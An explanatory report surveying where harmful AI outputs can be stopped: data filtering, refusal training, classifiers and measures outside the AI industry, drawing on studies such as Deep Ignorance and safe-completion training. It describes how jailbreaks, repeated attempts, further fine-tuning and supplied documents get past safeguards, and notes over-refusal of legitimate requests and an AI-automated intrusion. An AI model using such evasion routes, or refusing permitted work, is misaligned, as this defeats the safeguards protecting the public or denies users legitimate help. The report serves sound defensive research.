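# Where in the pipeline to intervene against harmful model outputs

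## The stages at which a harmful output can be stopped

Some people ask generative AI models for text, images, computer code or other data that they can use to do harm, such as a convincing scam letter or a fake nude of someone they are stalking. Such misuse can be stopped at four stages. Developers can remove material from the training data. They can train the model to decline certain requests. Whoever runs the model can screen requests and answers. Firms and agencies outside the AI industry can block what the attacker has to do next, such as opening an account, moving money or buying laboratory supplies.

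The subject is deliberate misuse, which Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define as using AI on purpose to cause harm. Harm that results from an accident or from incompetence therefore falls outside the subject, but François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, count careless deployment among the causes of many of today's most pressing AI risks.

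### One output, from data to damage

In seconds, a language model can write a fake letter from a company's director asking an employee to pay an invoice into a new account, but that ability took months to build. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, describes the steps in building it.

The developer first collects an immense amount of text from across the internet. Its workers clean the collection by deleting duplicates, balancing topics and sources, and removing some harmful or private material. The collection still contains what a model needs to write the fraudulent letter, mostly in ordinary business correspondence that nobody would think of removing.

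The next stage is pretraining. A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers own and others rent. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any style but does not consistently help with requests or decline them. If asked for the director's letter, it may write the letter or a news story about invoice fraud.

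Developers build that habit by fine-tuning, which is continued training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material. They give the model good answers to imitate and reward it for answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests it could fulfil. A model that declines to write the letter still has the knowledge to write it. Unlearning, which is also done at this stage, aims to remove that knowledge.

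The next stage is running the model. Its weights now stay fixed, and it computes each answer from the request it receives. Few users interact with a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Such a system can include a classifier, which scores text for signs of harm. The classifier can check the fraudster's request before the model answers, and the letter before the fraudster receives it. The company can also keep records, notice that one account has asked for forty such letters, and close the account. François and colleagues hold that safety is as much a property of the system as of the model, if not more so. The letter gives a good reason to agree, because its wording doesn't show whether the director asked for it.

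Different parties often control these steps. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes the developer who trains a model, the deployer who offers it to the public, the end user who types the request, and the fine-tuner who retrains the model or builds software around it. One company may have several of these roles. A shop whose chatbot runs on another firm's model is only a deployer, so it can write the chatbot's instructions and add filters, but it doesn't control the training data. Cloud companies, which rent out the computers, could in principle check who their customers are.

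Once the fraudster sends the letter, the remaining defences are outside the AI industry. An email provider may flag it, the employee may telephone the director, the bank may hold the payment, and the police may later trace the account. None of them has to know that a model wrote the letter. Anderljung and Hazell count this as a possible strength, since a defence that works against any fraudulent message may hold up better in the long run than one that depends on detecting AI-written text.

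### Closed services and open weights

Much of this assumes that the weights stay on the deployer's machines, as they do with a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through a chat window or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and change. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, and a few publish the training data and code along with the weights.

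Publishing a model's weights changes who holds the control that Ansari describes. Anyone who downloads them becomes the deployer and can also fine-tune the model. Request filters, records and account bans then operate only if that person sets them up. The effects of the developer's work on the training data and of refusal training remain in the weights, but the new owner can train the model further. The developer can't take the weights back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which according to Bengio and colleagues is a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to motivated people, who can find or keep copies elsewhere.

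Publishing models openly still has substantial benefits. Researchers can examine an open model closely, groups without the money to train their own can adapt one to a minority language, and a hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Open models are also nearly as capable as closed ones. In a statement of research priorities from a scientific meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) estimate that open models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. If that estimate holds, an ability that closed services guard today may be available for download within a year, and the safeguards on those services will have delayed access to it.

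### Where the damage occurs

Harmful outputs differ in how much must happen after the model finishes before they cause harm, and this largely determines who else can intervene.

Some outputs cause harm as soon as they exist, such as sexual images of children, or of real people made without their consent. Sharing the images makes the harm worse, and labelling them as synthetic does not undo it. Bengio and colleagues note that child sexual abuse material can cause harm even when everyone knows it is artificial. Outside the model, little can be done except to find the images, remove them and punish whoever made them.

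Help with a physical act is at the other extreme, because instructions for a biological weapon hurt nobody until someone has obtained equipment and regulated materials and carried out difficult procedures. Some experts think these barriers still seriously hinder novices. How far AI lowers them is uncertain, partly because the law and the danger of publishing results restrict the studies that could settle it. Arms control has long focused on materials. Anderljung and Hazell note that much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the chemicals and their precursors, but largely doesn't restrict information about toxicity and production.

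Deception and fraud work only if the content reaches someone, and distributing it often takes more resources than producing it. An influence campaign needs accounts that look authentic. Invoice fraud has to deceive only one person, but it also needs a way to receive the money.

In hacking, there can be almost no step between a model's output and the damage. An AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little supervision, can issue commands directly to a machine, so its output is already the attack. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. Outside the model, stopping such an attack depends on whether the target's owner has fixed known flaws and how quickly the owner notices an intruder. Defenders look for the same flaws as attackers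 and often send models the same requests.

Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. A blackmailer who makes a fake nude has already done harm, but still has to reach the victim and collect the payment.

### Cost, evasion and reach

The stages can be compared on three measures, one of which is the burden a safeguard imposes. This includes the money and computing power it uses and what legitimate users lose, either because a false alarm blocks their request, order or post or because the developer leaves out an ability they would use. *International AI Safety Report*, an interim update on safeguards (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of coding skill, which is highly valuable to honest programmers and also useful in offensive cyber operations. A developer who trains a model not to have this skill gives up much of what customers pay for.

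Researchers measure how hard a safeguard is to evade by how often attempts succeed, how many hours they take or how much money they cost. These figures mean little unless the reader knows who was trying and what access they had. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager using a chat window may not delay a trained team that has the model's weights.

A safeguard's reach depends on which of the four harms it can affect and whose models it covers. One company's classifier does nothing about requests to another company's model. A bank that holds a suspicious payment protects the customer regardless of which model, if any, wrote the letter, but it can do nothing about an abusive image whose owner never tries to sell it.

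These criteria conflict with one another. A filter that blocks anything even faintly related to viruses is harder to evade than a narrow one, but it also blocks many more requests from biology students.

### The misuse chain and its trade-off

Anderljung and Hazell offer the most explicit framework for weighing where to intervene. In what they call the misuse chain, an actor first needs capabilities, from AI and from elsewhere. The misuse then causes harm in some way that others may be able to limit or block. Afterwards, society can respond by punishing the actor or changing society's rules.

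The links in the chain do not match the four stages neatly. Data filtering, refusal training and classifiers all belong to the first link because they act on AI capabilities. Refusing to sell someone a dangerous chemical also belongs there, even though it happens wholly outside the model. Measures outside the model can therefore act early, before there is any harm to contain.

Almost every measure against misuse also hinders some legitimate use, which is their misuse-use trade-off. They express it as the product of two ratios:

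- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse caught ÷ average effect on a use caught)

(Their text inverts the definition of targetedness at one point, but the formula fits their argument.) Multiplying the ratios gives the harm prevented for each unit of legitimate value lost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service sees one misuse for every 10,000 legitimate uses, and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.1. A filter that catches 90 per cent of misuses and 1 per cent of legitimate uses, and stops both completely, has a targetedness of 90. The product is 9, so the filter is well worth having. Now suppose that most of the blocked attackers turn to another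 model, so that blocking them averts only a tenth of the harm. The product falls to 0.9, and the same filter does more harm than good. Much of the disagreement about which stage to intervene at is over how much harm blocking averts, and Anderljung and Hazell call for empirical estimates of the trade-off.

They expect measures that limit capabilities to be blunt, because those measures act far from the eventual harm and with little knowledge of the context. A question about the best way to hack a particular network may come from a criminal or from a security team hired by the network's owner. Later measures can take account of what someone made and how they used it. They still think early restriction is warranted when later measures are too weak, when the potential harm is very large, or when the restriction can be precise enough to spare most legitimate use.

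Anderljung and Hazell recommend different interventions for three kinds of misuse. Poisons designed with AI are hard to defend against once someone has made them, so the two favour keeping the design models behind a controlled service, with records and an approval process for legitimate researchers. They add that checks by chemical suppliers probably matter even more. For harmful images, they found the prompt filters of 2023 both too loose and too strict, and put more hope in invisible marks, added when an image is generated, that later help platforms recognise it as synthetic. For fraudulent emails aimed at a particular person, which read much like marketing, they think the best defence may be at the receiving end.

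### Four positions and what divides them

Advocates of filtering the training data argue that a model cannot reveal what it never learned, even after someone downloads it. Those who favour refusal training want to keep the knowledge available to legitimate users and teach the model when to withhold it. Advocates of classifiers prefer to intervene while the model is in use, when the company can check the actual request and update its defences without retraining the model. Those who favour acting outside the model argue that an attacker who has the answer still needs other things, such as materials, an audience or a vulnerable machine.

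Another view is that safeguards at different stages should be combined so that one can catch what another misses, which engineers call defence in depth. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues compare these layers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, with society's resilience as the last slice. The Singapore statement covers resilience under a separate heading because Bengio and colleagues think the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is insufficient.

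People who want safeguards at every stage still have to decide which to fund next, and that choice depends on several disputed questions. One is whether attackers lack knowledge; if they lack skill or materials instead, removing text from the training data gains little. Another is which safeguards still work once anyone can download the model. Much also depends on synthesis screening in biology (the checks that makers of synthetic DNA run on orders and customers), and on how much platforms and payment firms can stop when the harm is abusive images or deception. Finally, the case for layering depends on whether the safeguards have different weaknesses, or whether an attacker who gets past one tends to get past the next.

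## The case for filtering the training data

Someone who gets past a model's refusal training can use whatever the model has learned. Advocates of filtering the training data therefore want to prevent the model from learning the most dangerous information. *Deep Ignorance*, an article by EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, gives the example of a model that never learned how to build a bomb. Such a model would be of little use to a bomber, even if it were willing to answer.

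The case for filtering rests on the fact that models get most of their knowledge during pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. A little further training often brings back what unlearning seemed to have erased. Filtering the training data also helps if someone steals the model, because the stolen copy still lacks the knowledge even though it runs without the company's request filters.

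By 2025, several large developers had said they filtered training data for safety, but according to EleutherAI, none had published how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fairly modest filtering. The developer removed sexual content and unneeded personal data, and plans to add filters for individual harms later. Most of what the public knows about filtering out dangerous knowledge comes from a few experiments.

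### How a two-step filter works

A training collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and having a capable model read them all would cost too much. A two-step filter reduces the cost. First, a program searches every document for words from a list, mostly technical terms that seldom appear outside the unwanted subject, and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on labelled examples. It scores each document for how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject, and the developer deletes those that score above a threshold. This second step allows the developer to keep documents that only share some vocabulary with the subject, such as a news report about an outbreak in a hospital.

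The developer has to choose the filter's threshold and can use two measures to compare the options. Recall is the share of unwanted documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that were unwanted. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 unwanted ones. With a high threshold, the filter might remove 900 of the unwanted documents and 600 harmless ones, giving a recall of 90 per cent and a precision of 60 per cent. With a lower threshold, it might remove 990 unwanted documents and 9,000 harmless ones, which would raise recall to 99 per cent but reduce precision to about 10 per cent.

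Developers have good reason to prefer high recall when filtering out dangerous knowledge, because a model may learn a lot from the few documents that the filter misses. The harmless documents that such a filter also removes are mostly from neighbouring fields, so biology students and doctors are affected most. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter was poor, and may then have to retrain the model.

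### Removing a tenth of the documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which shares its title with EleutherAI's article, is the fullest public test of filtering. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They trained one on an unfiltered collection and the others on filtered versions of it. The models were otherwise the same, so the team could attribute any difference between them to the filter. Training used 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more science and instruction.

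The filter's word list had about 6,000 terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on risky areas of biology. The team removed every web document that contained at least two of the terms, 8.42 per cent of the total, without checking them with the classifier, because it preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For the last part of the training, it compared the word list alone, which removed 9.36 per cent of the documents, with the word list followed by the classifier, which removed 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing power that training took, so filtering added little to the financial cost.

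The team used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about weapons-related biology, to find out what the models had failed to learn. The questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for knowledge that is too dangerous to publish in a test. They cover only facts, whereas a real attempt to make a weapon would also take planning and laboratory skill. Some are also easy to guess, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model is never shown the possible answers side by side.

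On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that had gone through circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and 53 school and university subjects outside biology, but EleutherAI's article reports slightly lower general knowledge scores with the stricter filter. It concludes that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

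That conclusion seems a little strong for the evidence. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, so these were weak models with little specialist knowledge to lose. A multiple-choice test would also miss much of what a working biologist might want from a model. They also say that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect.

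The team then trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens from the papers that the test questions were based on. This training ran for 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The models learned some of the missing biology but still scored below the unfiltered model. Most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless further training, such as a company adapting a model to its own documents, restored none of the missing biology in the filtered models, although it soon undid the circuit breaking.

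EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness, because enough good data would teach a filtered model anything. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. They expect that an attacker would find it harder to get the right data than to pay for the computing. The effort needed to reverse a filter matters most for open models, and developers may be able to increase it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Retraining their billion-parameter model then took over 20 times as much effort as it did after filtering alone.

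O'Brien's team also tried to go further by adding documents full of false biology to the training data. They expected a model that had learned false claims to be harder to correct than one that had learned nothing about the subject. The method failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even bad biology taught them what biology questions tend to look like.

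### Filtering words instead of documents

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from the few that quoted a French sentence or two. This suggests that a model could also learn something dangerous from short passages in otherwise harmless documents. A filter that works on whole documents can either keep a long article with one dangerous paragraph or discard the whole article to remove that paragraph.

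In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens and keep the surrounding text. In one version of their method, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces those tokens, so the model never sees them.

One study tested filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models large enough to have dangerous abilities were too expensive to train, so the study used medical knowledge as a proxy. The aim was to produce a model that knew no medicine but still knew biology, one of the most closely related fields. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens preserved more knowledge of biology than filtering whole documents.

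Their best-known result is that, in the largest models, token filtering produced a "compute slowdown" of 7,000 times, against about 30 times for document filtering. The measure compares the computing power used to train the filtered model with the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to predict the words of medical articles equally poorly. With token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model given a seven-thousandth of the training. If the full training run cost $7 million, to use an invented price, the model would know as much medicine as $1,000 of ordinary training provides. With document filtering, it would know about $233,000 worth.

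Rathi and Radford separately tested how much further training an attacker would need to restore the medical knowledge, which the 7,000-fold figure does not measure. The token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much as one treated with a leading unlearning method. Because the slowdown measures how well the models predict text, which is different from giving useful advice, they also gave the models two medical exams. The filtered models scored close to chance. When the models answered health questions in their own words, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. One model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

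All this depends on a classifier that can judge single words, and very few labelled examples exist for training one. Rathi and Radford got their examples by finding features inside another language model that become active on medical text. They used these features to label a sample of tokens, then trained a much smaller classifier on that sample. Its labels disagreed with the originals for about 11 per cent of tokens. When they added random errors, even small increases made the filter much less effective. A poor classifier could still work if they set a very low threshold and trained a large enough model on the remaining data, but the model then did worse at everything. Better tools ease the trade-off between precision and recall, but a developer still has to choose a balance.

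### What legitimate users lose

A more cautious threshold has a much smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, aiming for no significant loss in any useful ability. Accuracy on questions about those weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The team calls this a 33 per cent reduction because guessing alone scores 25 per cent, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. The effect is real but small, and the model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

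Chen and colleagues could have removed more by lowering the threshold, but when they did so in tests, ordinary chemistry and biology suffered first. They also found that a classifier's accuracy in a trial doesn't guarantee that it will filter well. Their most accurate classifier in a trial on documents written by a language model followed a written description of harmful content. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the trial documents did not resemble real ones closely enough.

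Casper and colleagues report that a filter also had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. They say developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why results differ. Across the published work, they observe that removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, while removing a niche topic does not. This is uncomfortable for advocates of filtering, because it means filtering works best where legitimate users lose the most. It also makes hacking hard to address by filtering, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

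Anderljung and Hazell expect early measures to be blunt, and filtering the training data is the earliest. A filter withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers and terrorists, months before either makes a request.

The developer may also bear a commercial cost. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove poor-quality text, and mainly finds that with enough computing power and a limited supply of text, a language model can do best with no filter. If that also holds for safety filters, the cost of removing a tenth of the data will rise as developers run short of new text. O'Brien's team saw no such cost, but it had a large supply of text to replace what it removed.

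Filtering also faces a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could misuse safety techniques, points out that a filter can suppress any subject its owner dislikes. The owner can remove a historical event with a list of words, or a point of view with a classifier. Someone who alters a public collection of text can even influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. This is a fair objection, but filters can be misused this way whatever safety researchers do with them. The objection is a stronger argument for making developers publish what they remove than for leaving weapons research in the data.

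### Two versions from one training run

Filtering the training data removes the knowledge for every user. To avoid this, a developer could train a second model on the unfiltered data and offer it only to people it has checked. This soon becomes expensive, because each combination of permitted subjects needs its own training run, and at the largest scale even one run is a huge investment.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produce several versions of a model from a single training run. They give each layer of the network a large shared part and some small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Their main experiment had four modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's specialised code. When the model trains on a virology paper, the updates always go to the virology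 module but reach the shared part only about half the time. As a result, the module holds most of what the model learns specifically about virology. After training, the operator can switch the module on for an approved laboratory and off for everybody else.

At 800 million parameters, models with a module switched off came close to models that had never seen the restricted subject, and further training brought the subject back more slowly than it did after unlearning. The team wanted one version without any of the four subjects and four versions with one subject each. Filtering would have taken five training runs, so the method needed a fifth as much training. The modules also work together, so four of them allow 16 combinations.

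Modules also cope better than filtering with missing labels. In one test, only half of the data had labels. An ordinary filter has to treat an unlabelled virology paper as harmless, and the filtered model still did as well on restricted subjects as if it had received 85 per cent of normal training. With modules the figure was 60 per cent, probably because a module that has begun to specialise in virology also absorbs what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

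Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and do not know whether the method works at the size of leading commercial models, or what happens when a developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant, which could blur the separation. Where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, no arrangement of modules can separate them. Still, the method is the best answer so far to the complaint that filtering treats everybody alike. It suits a closed service best, because someone has to decide who gets which version. Before an open release, the developer would delete the sensitive modules, so legitimate researchers would lose them too.

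### Toxic text and abusive images

Filtering does much less against insults, threats and a general readiness to help with harmful requests than it does against unwanted knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) propose building safety into a model from the beginning, with a filter for harmful text as the first of four steps. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, Maini's group and another team both found that, after refusal training, some jailbreaks could work better on models trained on filtered text than on models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien's team also tested Maini's models and found no consistent benefit against further training.

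One explanation is that a model needs some experience of toxic text to recognise it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* mentions research suggesting that such text gives a model a clearer internal picture of toxicity and makes the behaviour easier to train away later. O'Brien and colleagues think this apparent objection to filtering applies only to tendencies, such as toxicity. Anyone who can write ordinary English can write an insult, so the ability doesn't depend on any particular set of documents. But a laboratory technique consists of exact facts that appear in few places, and a model that hasn't read them can't supply them, even if it would comply with a request to do so.

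Rathi and Radford have some evidence for this distinction. They took models trained on data with medical content filtered out and trained them further to decline health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens blanked out declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the rest. They explain that the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily have them refuse one branch and discuss another. The model trained with whole documents filtered out, however, declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

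The distinction also limits which harms filtering can prevent. Filtering is suited to preventing help with biological and chemical weapons, where the model would have to supply rare facts, but it does almost nothing to stop a model from writing fraudulent letters.

Images are a harder case because possessing the training data can itself be a crime. Thiel's group at Stanford found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, 2023). 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* (2024) puts the number of confirmed images at about a third of that. The suspected images made up about one in two million of the roughly 5.8 billion listed in the dataset, but the Stanford group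 thought it likely that they influenced what the generators could produce (Fortune, 2023). Some victims appeared in the dataset repeatedly.

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a new version, after removing links to known abuse material with the help of child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). Removing the links was plainly right, whatever it did for image generators, because the pictures harmed real children every time somebody copied them. But it didn't change the models that developers had already trained. A model trained on the cleaned dataset might also still produce new abusive images, because image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, which is what makes them useful.

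A much broader filter would remove every picture of a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes tests of such filters that used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse material. The filters gave closed models limited protection and open models none. They also made the models worse at depicting children in ordinary scenes. Even a filter this broad therefore does little by itself to prevent this harm.

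### What a model can work out or look up

Critics doubt that a filtered model will stay ignorant, even of scientific facts. Scientists worked out everything in the deleted documents from more basic knowledge, and a model with that knowledge that reasons well might do the same. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the basic science too, which would leave a model that few people would want.

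Nobody has settled whether models in practice infer filtered material from the documents that remain. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem and point to experiments in which language models inferred facts that no single training document had stated. Advocates of filtering can reply that it has so far become more effective as models have grown. Rathi and Radford saw this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues up to 5 billion. Roland's team suggests that small models improve in any subject mostly by getting better at general English, which filtering doesn't affect, while larger models gain more from the specialist text and so lose more when it is removed.

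These trends show that larger models do not readily learn a missing subject from the remaining data. They provide little evidence about reasoning, because all the models were small by today's standards and the researchers mainly measured how well they predicted text. Rathi and Radford accept that the trend could reverse and that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter missed. They argue that filtering would still help on a closed service, because a model that has to reason its way to an answer writes out more of its thinking, which gives a classifier more to detect.

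A model trained on filtered data may still be able to use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did about as well as chance. With the right summary in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use the summaries, which is one reason the team recommends combining it with filtering, although no combination withstood every test.

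A company running a closed service could make use of this weakness by giving everybody a filtered model and connecting it to a library of sensitive papers only for approved scientists. But anyone can run an open model and give it whatever sensitive papers they have. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues played down this danger in a footnote, arguing that a person who can find the right papers can also read them, so the model would add little.

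O'Brien has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open models and that his paper had made it look too promising. He thought he had been picturing the question-answering chatbots of 2025 and had not foreseen agents that do the work. He pointed out that he knows how to program and still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments. Someone who already has the papers might gain just as much from a model that can put them to use.

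He now worries that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks a lasting solution would also have to stop an open model from reasoning about a dangerous subject when a user supplies the facts. He believes this requires new science, not just larger versions of known methods. He expects strict filtering to work for now, but less well as models improve.

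## The case for training the model to withhold help

A model trained on filtered data can still use a dangerous paper if someone includes it in the request. Refusal training can help here, because a model can learn to decline harmful requests whether the facts come from its training, the user or a web search. It also leaves the knowledge in the model for a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask.

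The best argument for intervening at this stage is that the model has access to the whole conversation. It can take account of a user's earlier remark about wanting to hurt a neighbour, and when only part of a request is risky, it can answer the rest. Training the model this way also avoids the need to run separate safeguards alongside it. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) calls separate filters on requests and answers cumbersome and resource-intensive, whereas a model with the safeguard trained into its weights costs no more to run than before.

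### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually start refusal training by fine-tuning the model on harmful requests paired with good refusals and ordinary requests paired with good answers. Without the ordinary requests, the model would soon refuse nearly everything.

Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, collect the attacks that work and train the model to refuse them.

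OpenAI added a written policy to the training of its reasoning models o1 and o3. To prepare the training examples, it gave a model each request with the relevant rules and had it reason about them before answering. A second model filtered out the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the requests, the reasoning and the remaining answers, but left the rules out of the requests so that the new model would learn to apply them from memory.

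Training a model to withhold help depends on people specifying what they want. In their 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues note that raters can be inconsistent or systematically wrong, and that developers struggle to describe good behaviour precisely enough for every situation. Attackers also keep finding new approaches. For models released up to July 2025, developers' own figures suggested that a skilled attacker with ten attempts could get past the safeguards about half the time.

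Newer models are better at resisting jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks seeking help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a persistent attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 59 per cent chance that at least one of ten succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why OpenAI also uses classifiers and looks for misuse afterwards.

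Progress isn't steady across developers either. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also declined legitimate ones more often. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request or decline it, which works badly when the wording hides the user's purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to o3 for the same technical details. The model fully answered the neutral one and refused outright the one that sounded more suspicious.

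Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to judge the answer. The model learns to give a full answer when a request is harmless and a general one, without operational detail, when the subject is restricted. If even a general answer would be unsafe, it declines, briefly gives a reason and suggests something safer. During reinforcement learning, automated graders score each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product:

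reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone asks a risky question. A detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it receives a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, so it receives 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety receives 0.6. The training therefore favours the most useful answer that the rules allow. Minor violations reduce the reward less than severe ones, and a refusal can still receive a good reward if it offers a useful alternative.

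OpenAI changed its rules on wrongdoing to match. Previously the model had to refuse any request that too closely resembled a request for advice or instructions. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work. It should still refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the user asks for information it would give to anyone else.

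Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one on refusals and the other on safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version gave fewer unsafe answers to dual-use requests. On openly malicious requests, it was about as safe as the refusal-trained version and much more helpful, mostly because it offered cautions and alternatives where the other version refused.

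Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, broadly agreed. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90 per cent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

On another 620 prompts, related to biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, but the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Among answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so comparing the two matched versions gives better evidence for the method.

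These results are good evidence that judging the answer gives legitimate users more help without making the model less safe. They are much weaker evidence about determined attackers, because the prompts came from ordinary use. Reviewers still rated a tenth of the answers unsafe.

Developers can get some of this benefit with a model that still either answers or refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that distinction and tries to make the model's refusals more constructive.

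### What unlearning and circuit breaking change

After safe-completion training, a model still contains the details it leaves out of its answers. Unlearning is meant to remove those details from a trained model, which would take far less compute than filtering the data and training again.

The simplest method reverses pretraining by adjusting the weights to make text on the unwanted subject harder to predict, while training normally on other text to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Other methods work on the network's internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known of these, RMU, along with the WMDP-Bio questions. RMU trains a few layers to produce meaningless numbers for text about the unwanted subject and the same numbers as before for other text.

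Circuit breaking extends this idea from dangerous knowledge to harmful answers of any kind. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and train a second copy. The training penalises similarity between the two copies' representations on harmful answers, and differences between them on ordinary conversations and proper refusals. If the trained model starts to write a harmful answer, its representations should diverge from the original's and the answer should become incoherent.

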